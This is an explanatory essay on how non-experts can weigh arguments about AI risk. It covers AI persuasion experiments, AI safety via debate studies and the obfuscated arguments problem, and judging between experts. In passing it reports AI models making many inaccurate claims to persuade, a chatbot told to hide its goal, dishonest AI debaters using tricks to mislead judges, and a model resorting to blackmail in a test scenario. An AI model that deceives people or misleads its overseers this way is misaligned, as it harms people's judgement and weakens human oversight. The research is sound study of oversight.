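When the models made more claims, a larger share of them were also inaccurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of claims as accurate overall, but when one version of GPT-4o used a strategy of giving facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive settings, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, and 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7.

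The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people were persuaded. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, although this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the settings, inaccurate claims also did not add persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

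A second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, as well as professional fundraisers and members of the public. The debaters chose the issues, had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
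|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but they still lost to it. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

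The restriction changed the AI's speed, length and number of claims at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The coached debaters' results suggest that the number of claims wasn't the only thing that mattered. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of only four or five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and did no better, so the debaters must have been doing something else well.

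A large number of claims can persuade people without adding evidence. Ten good reasons are usually better than two, but a skilled persuader can find plenty of claims for either side. If the AI could have produced 37 claims for the opposite position just as easily, the number 37 has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change anyone's mind. Only the content of the claims can count as evidence, and 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation is more than two a minute, too many for anyone to check.

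People didn't seem to notice when a persuader's claims were false. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned a lot just as often from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. This is evidence against the idea that the AI simply overwhelmed people, because the two-route account would predict that opinions formed without careful thought fade faster. The fading doesn't mean that people had corrected a mistake, since they forget good reasons as well as bad ones. But it does suggest that anyone who feels newly convinced after a long conversation could wait before acting.

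### Knowing that someone wants to persuade you

Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. Just before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such a notice protects people. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Opinions moved 12.6 points towards the policy with no notice and 13.1 points with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI anyway, so the label gave them no new information.

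A third group saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order not to reveal its goal. Their opinions moved only 6.3 points. They also argued back more in their own minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effects of the different parts of this notice. Learning that a chatbot has been told to hide its purpose is a good reason to distrust it, and a notice that read only "this chatbot wants to change your mind" might have less effect. They also chose issues on which people had previously been fairly easy to persuade. More importantly, they did not test whether people became better at rejecting false claims in particular. The notice might reduce an honest chatbot's influence as much as a dishonest one's, just as people who spotted the slant in the detective debates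 became more sceptical but no more accurate.

Readers can sometimes tell from the title what an AI safety argument is meant to persuade them of, as with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The purpose of a chatbot's answer to "Is AI dangerous?" is less obvious, because the user can't see what instructions the chatbot's developer has given it.

### AI-written safety arguments

These results apply to arguments about AI risk only by inference, because the conversations were about political issues such as immigration and taxation, and the debates were about fictional crimes. The effects could be larger for AI risk, since most people know little about AI safety, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. They could also be smaller, because people may be wary of an AI system's opinion about whether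 AI systems are safe. Essays may also persuade less than conversations. In the 2025 experiments, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from one.

Length and thoroughness will most likely become worse cues to how well a conclusion is supported. A long essay with dozens of references used to take someone weeks, and a person who had spent weeks on a subject had usually learned something about it. An AI system can now write that essay in moments, arguing for either alarm or reassurance, so the essay's existence is very weak evidence for its conclusion.

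A long list of facts may also fail to address the dispute, which Koçak and colleagues found is mostly about causes and forecasts rather than current facts. An AI system could change someone's mind about extinction with 37 true statements about chip sales, laboratory tests and company policies, without offering any evidence on whether future systems will seek power or whether people could stop them.

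Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that companies building persuasive AI could decide which positions their models argue for. These companies have a special stake in whether their own products are dangerous, which they don't have in most political issues.

Rewriting an argument in plain words can remove some of these cues. For example, the invented alarming sentence "Under distributional shift, mesa-optimisers will exhibit catastrophic goal misgeneralisation" means that an AI system in an unfamiliar situation will pursue the wrong goal, with disastrous results. The experiment with keys and chests supports the part about the wrong goal but not the part about disaster. An invented reassuring sentence, "Defence-in-depth protocols ensure robust containment", means that the company has several safeguards and that they will work. The reader can then ask for evidence that they will work. The plain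 version helps readers find the premises, but easy texts also make people overconfident, so it doesn't help them decide whether the premises are true.

A plausible explanation can also make AI judges more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 AI models as judges of answers to questions about images. Each model saw the image and a proposed answer, sometimes with a plausible explanation of why the answer was right. Adding an ordinary explanation raised the average acceptance rate for correct answers from 77% to 87%, and for wrong answers from 58% to 70%. The likelihood ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, went from about 1.3 to about 1.2. The explanations therefore made the models easier to convince, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong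 ones. Deliberately persuasive explanations worked no better than ordinary ones.

Many of these models were small, and two of the larger ones resisted the effect. Judging an image is also different from judging an argument about the future. But the result suggests a precaution for anyone who wants an AI system to check an argument. They could give it the premises one at a time, without the author's explanation of why each is true, and ask what evidence there is for and against each one.

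## Does hearing both sides help a non-expert find the right answer?

An obvious protection against a persuasive but mistaken argument is to hear from someone who wants to defeat it. Courts rely on this, and so does the proposal to supervise advanced AI systems by having two of them argue. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe this as a game in which the two systems answer a question, take turns making short statements, and try to convince a human judge.

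"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may have forgotten about passports, but each debater has a reason to mention whatever the other leaves out. The judge also doesn't need to hear everything about Alaska and Bali, because the debaters focus on the point where they disagree. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch two professionals play and see who wins.

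The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test and list reasons to doubt it. Judges may believe whatever fits their existing opinions, or may not understand the arguments. A debate also follows one line of argument, while some conclusions depend on many pieces of weak evidence.

Researchers test whether the opponent makes a difference by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one advocate, who may be defending a wrong answer. Usually, the advocate defends the wrong answer in half the cases, so a judge who always believed the advocate would be right 50% of the time.

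### Judges who had not read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success with human judges. Nineteen people, most of them student debaters at New York University, took turns debating and judging questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single expert argued for one answer. If the two formats were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

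In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant was defending the wrong answer and the judge never got the key evidence out of them. In a debate, an opponent would have had every reason to quote it. Judges got debates wrong for other reasons, which sometimes overlapped. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the side with the right answer failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from that side, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

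*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions but had AI models do the arguing. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after hearing a lone consultant and 60% with no help. In further tests with AI judges, making both debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, while making a consultant more persuasive made them less accurate. This is good evidence for debate because it suggests that, at least on these questions, skill helps the debater with the right answer more than it helps their opponent.

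But the judges in both experiments were at a disadvantage mainly because they weren't allowed to read the stories, which they could have understood. A debater could sometimes settle a dispute by quoting one sentence. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this is a "limited notion of expertise gap". By contrast, someone reading about AI safety can download the paper but may not be able to tell whether the experiment supports its conclusion.

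### Disputed claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate and consultancy on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They asked 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The judges took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies with AI models. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

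Among mainstream judges, final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics the gap was only 4.7 points, which could easily be chance. Debate improved both groups by about seven points, so these gaps don't show that it works mainly for people whose general views are already right. The gaps differ because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, while the sceptics' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges gave it up 60% of the time and sceptics 39% of the time.

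Judges also gave more accurate probabilities after debate than after consultancy. On the squared-distance score, where lower is better, they scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who said "50%" every time would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy. The results are less certain than 448 sessions would suggest, because the same 68 people judged several claims each.

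### Ten scientific subjects

The newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), is the most relevant for lay readers. It covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. Each question paired a true statement with a plausible false one. For example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it paid for research into them and then gave up. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

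Of the 92 people who read a debate on their question, 38 (41.3%) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one (35% of those who were wrong at first), and four switched from right to wrong (11% of those who were right at first). This difference is direct evidence that people had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

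Consultancy also changed many people's answers, but didn't make them more accurate overall. Of 80 people, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than debate produced.

Guessing between two statements gives an average score of 50%. The debate group's final score of 57.6% is not impressive, because 92 people guessing at random would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The group also started unusually low, perhaps because the false statements were designed to be plausible or because of bad luck. The nine-point difference between the final scores after debate and consultancy could also be due to chance, since the groups were small. The pattern of switching is much stronger evidence that debate helped.

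Hearing both sides helped only somewhat. Participants who began with the wrong general picture, such as believing that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, improved from 20% to 44% correct.

A further 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the score expected from guessing, and the result is far from significant after correction for the number of tests. This evidence doesn't support Carro and colleagues' suggestion that the benefit of debate carried over. The score is close to the 57.6% in the main debate group, but that doesn't show that either group did better than chance. Following a debate about one AI experiment may not make someone better at judging the next one.

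Here are the four experiments together:

| Experiment | Right answers with debate | Right answers with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | about 50% → 84% | about 50% → 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% (separate test without help) → 88% | 60% (separate test without help) → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

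In every experiment, judges were roughly nine or ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But their accuracy reached 80% only when the debaters could quote from a story that the judges had not read. The experiments differ in many other ways, so the hidden text may not fully explain the higher accuracy.

Experiments with AI judges suggest when debate may help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem, a second criticised the solution and a weaker third decided whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just noting that the critic disagreed. One critique provided nearly all the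 benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the condition makes sense for people too. If a critic says that an AI safety argument confuses "can" with "will", a lay reader can check this by rereading the argument. But the reader may have to trust a critic who says that an experiment used the wrong training method.

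### A mistake that nobody can find

Even excellent debaters might not be enough to help a non-expert find the right answer. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes debates about physics in which the side with the wrong answer could build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be right for the conclusion to follow, and one of them is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step, and the judge has time to check ten steps at random. All ten will be fine 99% of the time, compared with 100% if the argument were sound. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so a judge who finds no error should raise a 20% credence that the argument is sound to about 20.2%.

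Hearing the opponent doesn't help a non-expert judge a flawed argument if the honest debater knows it contains a mistake but can't find it. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

In mathematics, someone can know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake in the argument for it. For example, a test can prove that a huge number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can then pick some value X and claim that the number has no factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but reliably saying which would require finding the factors, which is far harder than proving that they exist. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably spot this trick, because the two sides' arguments look so different. They found the physics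 arguments much harder to tell apart.

Experts also know many things that they can't prove to a lay person step by step. An engineer with 20 years' experience may be justifiably 90% sure that a design will fail, partly because of an instinct built up from hundreds of other designs. An argument that justified this confidence in steps anyone could check might be impossibly long, and even the engineer might not be able to find a mistake in it.

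Barnes and Christiano proposed ways to counter some of the simpler tricks AI debaters use. For example, to stop a debater from changing what an ambiguous statement meant, they proposed saving a copy of the debater when it made the statement and questioning the copy later. This doesn't help when neither side knows where the mistake is. For such cases, they suggest trusting only arguments that are short enough to check or that would still hold despite a few mistakes. An argument with three independent reasons, each sufficient on its own, is therefore safer than a chain of 1,000 steps.

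Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose that one AI debater break the question into steps and the other estimate the probability that each step is right, instead of having to pick out the bad one. In the example above, the honest debater could give every step 99.9%. The dishonest debater would then have to show that some of those figures were wrong, which is difficult without knowing where the mistake is. The proposal is mathematical and doesn't show that a lay judge could follow the result.

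Another approach keeps the single advocate but gives the judge a better way to check its answer. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a person checks parts of an AI system's answer and accepts it only if enough of them pass. This could work for a conference schedule, where checking a random requirement has a known chance of exposing a clash. Each extra check makes a bad schedule less likely to pass, but also gives a tired person another chance to reject a good one. The method requires a claim that is definitely true or false, and a known chance that each check will catch an error. Nobody knows that chance for an argument about what superintelligent AI would want.

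### Judging other people's arguments

Psychology offers some reason to be optimistic about lay judges. Mercier and Sperber argued in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that human reasoning evolved mainly to help people exchange arguments, not to help them think by themselves. Speakers want to persuade, so they look for points that support their side. Listeners lose out if they are misled, but also if they reject everything, so they need to recognise good arguments. If this is right, people should be better at judging other people's arguments than their own.

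In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier gives the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, and if left alone they find reasons to support that answer. The right answer is 5 cents, which is easy to confirm once someone points out that the bat must then cost $1.05. Even three-year-olds can tell some good arguments from bad ones. They tend to believe someone who says a dog went a certain way "because I've seen him go in this direction" over someone who just repeats the claim.

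Groups can do far better than individuals on hard logic problems. Wilson Quarterly (2011) reports a study from Mercier and Sperber's article in which people got about 10% of the answers to a logic test right alone and 80% in groups. If each person has a 10% chance of solving a problem alone, a group would need about 15 people to have an 80% chance that at least one of them could solve it. Unless the groups were that large, the discussion itself probably helped people find the answer.

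Mercier and Landemore expect groups to reason better than individuals when they discuss diverse opinions, but not when everyone already agrees. Ten people who all fear AI, or who all think the fear is silly, may only give one another more reasons to be sure.

Other evidence counts against the idea that people judge arguments well. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's students preferred the invalid argument about Linda to the valid one, although they had no stake in either. Mercier's account allows that people can recognise a good argument and still reject its conclusion if it conflicts strongly with what they already believe. That is often reasonable, but it doesn't explain the students' preference for the invalid argument.

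Discussion did not help in the experiment on scientific subjects. Carro and colleagues had 127 people read a debate and then discuss it in small online groups for up to ten minutes. Participants were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. People in a chat room cannot prove to each other how much energy a fusion reactor produced, as they could with the answer to a logic test.

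A group of lay readers can check some parts of an AI safety argument better than others. They have a good chance of noticing that "people can prevent it" does not imply "people will prevent it", because one person who spots the gap can show it to the rest. They have no comparable way to settle whether future systems will seek power.

### Where AI risk differs

All the accuracy figures in these experiments depend on an answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had AI models debate moral and other contested questions that have no answer key. Some came from a collection that includes whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers could measure which side persuaded the judge, but not whether the judge was right. The AI Impacts poll had the same limit when it showed people counterarguments, and so would any other experiment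 on AI risk.

The experiments also guarantee that one of two answers is right, so a judge who finds a fatal flaw in one knows the other is right. This doesn't work when one debater gives human extinction a 90% chance and the other gives it 1%. Even if 90% is shown to be too high, the right figure could be 40% or 10%, so both debaters could be badly wrong.

Both sides in the dispute over AI may also be sincere, as Alexander and Pinker appear to be. A liar must avoid certain facts and keep a false story consistent, which gives an honest opponent something to attack. Carro and colleagues (2025) point out that someone who sincerely believes a false answer doesn't have this disadvantage. Such a person may argue for it just as well as an opponent argues for the truth.

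Public arguments about AI are also less fair than those in the experiments. Researchers usually match the two sides in skill and give them equal space and the same evidence, but in public the better writer may be on the wrong side. Slanted wording and speaking order may also affect people's judgements, as they may have in the detective-story debates.

Debate should still be useful for the parts of the dispute that evidence can settle now. If one side says that an AI model resorted to blackmail, the other can point out that researchers had set up the situation, and a reader can confirm both claims in the original report. To test whether debate improves predictions, researchers could ask people to read debates about what AI will be able to do in a year, give probabilities, and have them scored when the year is over. Even if debate improved those scores, it might not improve estimates of extinction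 risk, because in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament people's estimates of that risk were almost unrelated to their accuracy on short-term questions.

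## Can a non-expert pick the right expert instead?

A reader who can't tell which argument about AI is sound might still be able to tell which person to believe. Most people choose doctors and mechanics this way. The choice gets harder when two qualified people contradict each other and the reader doesn't share their expertise. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem.

### Is trust in experts blind?

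The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that a lay person's trust in an expert is blind. A lay person who believes a physicist doesn't have the physicist's reasons and usually couldn't assess them. Hardwig still thought people could gain knowledge this way, as long as the physicist knows the claim is true. But when two physicists disagree, blind trust gives no reason to pick one over the other.

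Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that we can have our own reasons for thinking that someone else has good reasons. If you are sitting in a car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic, you may reasonably believe the descriptions. But if you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, you should stop believing them, and you can work this out without checking the traffic yourself.

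Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a lay person could use in the same way:

1. how well each expert argues against the other
2. how many other experts agree with each
3. how people who judge expertise rate them, including through degrees and posts
4. what interests and biases they have
5. how often they have been right before

A lay reader can see when one side answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman takes this as some sign of greater knowledge. Speed and polish are much weaker signs, because coaching produces them too. Grundmann, in *Experts*, doubts that even answering every objection is much evidence of knowledge, since a quack can have a reply to everything and only an expert can tell whether the replies are good. The persuasion experiments support Grundmann, because an AI system that makes 37 claims in one conversation will rarely leave an objection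 unanswered, whichever side it argues for.

Degrees and prizes show that someone once mastered a subject, which may not be the subject they are talking about now. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that HIV causes AIDS.

On experts' interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs. In it, 38% of nonprofit organisations' reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of drug companies' reports. Companies may have studied better drugs, which would explain part of the gap. But suppose both groups studied equally good drugs, half the drugs were bad, and no good drug got an unfavourable report. Then 10% of the companies' reports on bad drugs were unfavourable, compared with 76% of the nonprofits'. When a company's report is not unfavourable, the likelihood ratio in favour of the drug being good is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. For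 a nonprofit's report, it is 1/0.24, or about 4.2. The company's report may well be true, but it is weak evidence because a bad drug would probably have got a similar report.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can judge today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can see whether it happens. If astronomers keep getting such predictions right, lay people can infer their expertise without learning any astronomy. They can then give some trust to the people whom those astronomers train or recommend. But track records are hard to get. A juror can't look up how often an expert witness has been right, and Grundmann adds that experts in many fields make no predictions that the public could check.

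### When another signature adds nothing

Counting experts seems easier than assessing them, but Goldman argues that agreement among more experts isn't always stronger evidence. If 1,000 researchers sign an open letter saying that AI could cause a catastrophe, whether that is better evidence than one researcher saying so depends on why the other 999 signed.

Call the first expert X and the second Y. The likelihood ratio for both of them endorsing a claim is

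P(X and Y given true) / P(X and Y given false) = [P(X given true) / P(X given false)] × [P(Y given X and true) / P(Y given X and false)]

The last bracket is what Y adds. If Y would follow X whether or not the claim is true, the top and bottom of that bracket are equal, so Y multiplies the ratio by 1 and adds nothing. The same holds if Y copies X only 40% of the time, provided that the rate is the same for true claims and false ones.

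Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 20% in the letter's claim, and the first signatory would sign 60% of the time if it were true and 30% if it were false. That signature has a ratio of 2 and raises the reader's credence to 33%. What the second signature does depends on the signatory:

| Second signatory, once the first has signed | Signs if true | Signs if false | Ratio | Reader's credence after both |
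|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs whatever the first one signs | 100% | 100% | 1 | 33% |
| Copies the first one 40% of the time | 40% | 40% | 1 | 33% |
| Usually follows, but catches some mistakes | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 40% |
| Judges the claim separately | 60% | 30% | 2 | 50% |

Ten signatories who judged the claim separately would raise the reader's confidence in it from 20% to 99.6%. But if only five of the 1,000 judged it separately and the other 995 signed out of respect for them, the letter counts as five opinions, and the reader's confidence should rise only to 89%. An opposing letter with 50 signatories, five of whom were equally good judges and judged separately, would bring the reader back to 20%.

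Opinions can depend on each other even when nobody copies anyone else. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a case in which millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. They all say the chicken is male. One person, using an equally reliable method based on head movements, says it is female. The millions count as one opinion, because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would all agree.

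When 1,000 researchers have each checked and accepted the same argument for AI risk, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had reached the conclusion by a different route. It is still stronger evidence than one researcher's view, because people do misapply arguments. The same applies to 1,000 sceptics who all reason that earlier panics about technology came to nothing. Wright argues in *Value of independence between experts* that a group with varied perspectives is less likely to agree on a mistake, because its members can criticise an idea from more directions.

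An open letter also omits the people who read it and refused to sign. A reader learns more from a survey that counts the refusals, even if it includes far fewer people.

### Followers who chose their leader

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that an opinion adds no evidence if it depends completely on someone else's, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate the objection with several sensible people who believe tomorrow will be cold only because a certain forecaster said so. These people know nothing about weather, but they know the forecaster's record and may be good judges of forecasters, so their agreement gives us more reason to believe the forecast.

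I think Coady is right about the example, but Goldman's formula can accommodate it. Imagine a forecaster who is equally likely to be good or useless. A good one predicts cold on 80% of the days that turn out cold and 20% of the others. A useless one predicts cold half the time, whatever the weather turns out to be. A follower repeats the forecast only if the forecaster passes vetting, which 90% of good forecasters and 30% of useless ones do.

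A forecaster who is right about tomorrow is more likely to be a good one, and so more likely to have passed. The follower therefore agrees with a true forecast of cold about 67% of the time and with a false one about 47% of the time, a ratio of 1.4. If the probability of cold starts at 20%, the forecast alone raises it to 32%, and the follower's agreement raises it to 40%. Agreement from a second forecaster working separately, instead of the follower, would have raised it to 46%.

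Barnett's account explains why. The follower's agreement is evidence only if we didn't already know how their vetting of the forecaster had turned out. If we knew that they trusted the forecaster, we could have predicted that they would agree. So a signature on a letter about AI counts for a little if the signatory looked into the organisers' record and might have turned them down, but for nothing if they would have signed anything the organisers wrote.

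Letters that show earlier names create another problem, which economists call an information cascade. The tenth person to sign may have private doubts but reasonably conclude that nine people can't all be wrong. The eleventh person then sees ten names and none of the doubts, so a long list can reflect only what the first two or three people thought.

### Does using the clues take expertise?

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is much more confident in lay people than Hardwig was. Anderson argues that citizens can assess who is qualified, who is honest and whether the qualified people agree, even though they can't assess climate science itself. Anderson calls this "easy for anyone of ordinary education" who can use the web. For example, a quick search shows whether someone has a doctorate, still does research in the field, or has won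 major awards.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that these are the right things to look for but denies that lay people can use them to settle a serious dispute. For example, climate sceptics challenge the experts' independence by saying the consensus is groupthink. To answer them, a lay person would have to know how much climate scientists ought to rely on one another. Some reliance is healthy, since a biologist who refused to take evolution on trust would get little done. But the healthy amount varies from field to field, and only people in the field know what it is.

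Levy finds the same problem with the other clues. Frederick Seitz, a physicist who joined the campaign to cast doubt on climate science, had strong credentials as a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Sceptics point out that climate scientists need grants, and non-experts need to know how research works to see why a grant corrupts less than an oil company's money. When a track record is easy to read, people have usually used it to settle the dispute already, so the disputes that remain are those where the clues are hard to use.

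According to Levy, people who check credentials are extending trust they already have. Two people can use a professorship as a clue in the same way and still disagree about whether to trust the professor, because one trusts universities and the other thinks they are corrupt. Checking more carefully would not help the second person.

This argument gives strong reason to doubt that the clues will correct people who trust the wrong institutions, but weaker reason to think the clues are useless to everyone else. Levy asks whether lay people can reliably decide who is right, but a clue can be useful without settling that question. For example, a reader needs no expertise to learn something from the fact that a witness was blindfolded. Levy accepts that reminders to check credentials and funding sometimes help people who already trust the right institutions.

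Anderson's method also works well for climate science, the case Anderson chose, because it is an established field whose members overwhelmingly agree. Grundmann, too, gives the most weight to agreement among scientists. Without such agreement, non-experts can still use the method to expose a fraud, but not to choose between two honest professors.

### Advice that money can't buy

Legislators and donors can hire advisers, but John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, argued in the essay "What Money Cannot Buy" (2020) that this doesn't solve the problem, because a buyer who can't tell real expertise from a good imitation may pay for the imitation. A related essay, "When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth", gives the example of an American president who wants the economy to grow. Somebody probably knows which orders would achieve this, but the president can't pick that person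 out from the millions who claim to know, many of them sincerely.

Offering more money can even make a donor less likely to hire a real expert. Suppose 100 people apply to advise a donor on AI risk and five of them understand it. The donor's interview passes 80% of those who understand it and 40% of the rest, so four of the 42 who pass understand AI risk, or about 10%. If doubling the fee brings in 100 more applicants who don't understand it, the share falls to four in 82, or about 5%.

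Choosing an expert is easier when the non-expert can see the result. A car owner who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car starts after a repair. Similarly, a donor who cares about AI risk can pay for an experiment that other people can repeat, or for forecasts whose outcomes will be known next year. But no one can demonstrate to the donor that a future superintelligence will be safe, so on that question the donor still has to judge the expert.

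### Who is an expert on AI risk?

Goldman distinguishes experts who know the true answers in a field from experts who know its evidence and debates. Several writers on each side of the AI dispute know the evidence and debates, but nobody can yet show that these writers know the true answers about extinction.

It is also unclear which field the question belongs to. Levy warns about "epistemic trespassing", where experts judge matters outside their own field. By that standard, Pinker, a psychologist, and Alexander, a psychiatrist, are both trespassing when they estimate the danger from AI. But so is a computer scientist who predicts how governments would respond to a rogue system. An estimate of extinction risk draws on so many fields that almost anyone who gives one has to judge some matters outside their own.

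*What do experts know* points out that positions offered as expert opinion often contain value judgements from outside the expert's field. For example, the recommendation that companies should stop building larger models depends both on how AI works and on how much risk is acceptable for how much benefit, and a computer science degree doesn't give anyone special authority on the second question.

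A non-expert can't choose between the two sides by comparing credentials. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for discoveries about how to train neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun thinks such fears are badly mistaken. The work that won them the award is relevant to this dispute but doesn't cover most of it.

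Counting supporters doesn't show a non-expert which experts to trust either. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause received more than 30,000 signatures. BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a letter that year calling AI a force for good rather than a threat to humanity, and it received about 1,300. The difference doesn't measure how strong each case was. AI Impacts' survey of researchers is a better guide than either list, but the researchers disagree widely.

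Agreement within each camp is also weaker evidence because its members share influences. Many people who work on AI risk know one another and learned the arguments from the same few authors. Many sceptics think of AI as an ordinary tool, and they could all be wrong if that view is wrong.

### What people gain by warning or reassuring

When the chief executive of an AI company warns about AI, people often reply that the warning is advertising. This reply has some merit. Investors may be drawn to a company that says its product is powerful, even if it also says the product is dangerous. The company may also hope that its warnings will lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or give it a reputation for responsibility.

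But warnings can also hurt companies. The groups that went to court in San Francisco in November 2026 used the companies' own statements about destroying humanity against them. Warnings can also bring regulation and frighten customers. Reassurance helps sell products and keep regulators away, though it will look terrible after an accident. Since a leader could profit from either message, neither is clearly a confession against interest. As with the drug companies' reports, this moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, but it doesn't turn a warning into evidence of safety.

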